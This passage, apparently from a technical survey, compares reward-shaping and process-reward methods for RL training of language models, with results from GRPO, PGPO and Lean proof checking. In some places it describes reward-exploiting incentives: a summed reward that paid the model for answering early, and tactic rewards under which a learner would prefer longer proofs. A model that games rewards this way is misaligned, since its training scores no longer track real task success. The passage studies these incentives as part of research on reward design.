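The sum rewarded the model for writing its answer early, because an early answer raised both scores. Training on the sum increased reward fastest at first, but the final reward was lower than with ordinary GRPO. An early answer doesn't raise the difference between the scores, because it raises both equally. The ablation is good evidence for subtracting the scores rather than adding them, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the full method gains over ordinary GRPO.

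Feng and colleagues treat the score before and after the call as a potential and repeat the proof that such shaping preserves the optimal policy. They say the proof does not guarantee this for the whole method, because they normalise the values within each group and the short answers only approximate the value of a state.

The proof also needs a shaping reward for every step, including the reasoning before the tool call and the end of the answer, but the method rewards only the call itself. Suppose two runs both end correctly, but one was already right before the crop and the other was wrong. The first receives 0 for its tool call and the second receives 2. Both runs get the same outcome reward, so the extra reward favours the one that reasoned worse at the start. Feng and colleagues limit this effect by giving the extra reward a weight of 0.15.

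### Learning from other attempts at the same task

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to score useful actions in failed runs. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent may correctly open the cabinet where a mug belongs, then wander off and fail. An earlier method, GiGPO, compares actions that different runs took after the same observation and scores each by how its run ended, so opening the cabinet scores no better than a useless action in another failed run.

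PGPO sets the potential of an observation to the average later return of all runs in which it appeared. Suppose this is 0.3 for the closed cabinet and 0.6 for the open one. Opening the cabinet then earns 0.3, even in a run that fails, while standing still earns 0. The method needs no extra runs because it reuses the group that GRPO samples anyway.

It then normalises these differences among all actions taken after the same observation. All the differences subtract the same starting potential, so it cancels, leaving a comparison of the potentials of the resulting states, rescaled by how much those potentials vary.

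| Method | Household tasks, familiar | Household tasks, new | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 70.1% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 90.2% | 84.8% | 66.5% |
| HGPO | 92.8% | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| PGPO | 93.0% | 88.7% | 75.0% |

These success rates are for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PGPO again led on the familiar tasks and in the shop, but on new tasks it reached 90.8%, lower than the older GiGPO's 92.2%.

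PGPO adds the potentials to a step-level signal like GiGPO's and reduces their weight on tasks where the agent often succeeds. The potentials helped only when their weight was limited. With full weight on every task, success on familiar tasks was 87.6%, compared with 89.7% for the step-level signal alone. Zheng and colleagues say they use potentials as a training signal, not as a change of reward with the theorem's guarantee. They also warn that the estimates are noisy when few runs share an observation or few runs succeed.

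### A proof checker that marks each step

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) takes its process reward from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which of them contain errors. In a valid proof, every tactic earns 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first faulty tactic earn −0.05, and that tactic and all later ones earn −0.1. The method subtracts the group's average outcome from each tactic's reward and adds the result to the outcome advantage at the tactic's first token.

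The table gives the share of theorems that each model proved in at least one of 64 attempts.

| Model and test | Before training | Outcome only | Outcome and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

With 32 attempts, training with the combined reward scored 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than outcome-only training in all four rows. The gains are small, but they require almost no extra computation because outcome-only training also has to run the checker.

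Kim and Yun interpret their reward through a potential equal to the chance of completing the proof, but state that they claim no formal guarantee. They show that the tactic rewards in any single proof can be written as differences in potential, by setting the final potential to zero and working backwards. But a valid three-tactic proof gives the theorem a starting potential of −3, and a ten-tactic proof of the same theorem gives −10, so no single potential fits both. A learner that maximised the total reward would prefer the longer proof, much as the corridor agent preferred to keep collecting a step bonus. Their update instead credits each tactic with only its own reward, and the average proof length stayed stable.

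Their interpretation also assumes that every tactic without an error raises the chance of success, but one of their own examples contradicts this. On a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model wrote a series of valid tactics that couldn't lead to a proof, and only the last tactic failed. The earlier ones still received the milder penalty.

### Stopping before the optimum

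The formula for π* gives the optimum among all possible distributions over answers. A neural network can represent only some of these distributions, and training stops after a limited number of updates. No theorem guarantees that the network comes close to the optimum that two rewards share.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how far a trained model can fall short of the optimum. The model had to write an exact sequence and received a reward only at the end. In one setting, GRPO with a reference penalty failed on 14.5% of sequences of length 7 and 27.6% of length 8. Without the penalty, it failed on 66.6% and 92.5%. Although the penalty moves the optimum slightly away from perfect answers, it brought the trained model much closer to them in this setting.

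A good step signal doesn't guarantee higher accuracy either. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a heavily weighted process reward stayed almost exactly aligned with an independent estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy, but accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The model's output also became more random and moved far from the original model's. With lower weights, the results were equivalent to those of outcome-only training within a margin of three points.

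There is some evidence from robot training that different rewards can lead to similar results. *WoVR* (2026) compared a learned reward for progress with a reward for success alone. The progress reward sped up early learning but made collecting experience take about three times as long, and final performance was similar under both. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) proves that any optimal policy for its process reward is also optimal for the outcome reward, and reports that learning was about twice as fast on one type of robot model. Neither result shows that a language model trained for a few hundred updates would learn the same policy under both rewards.
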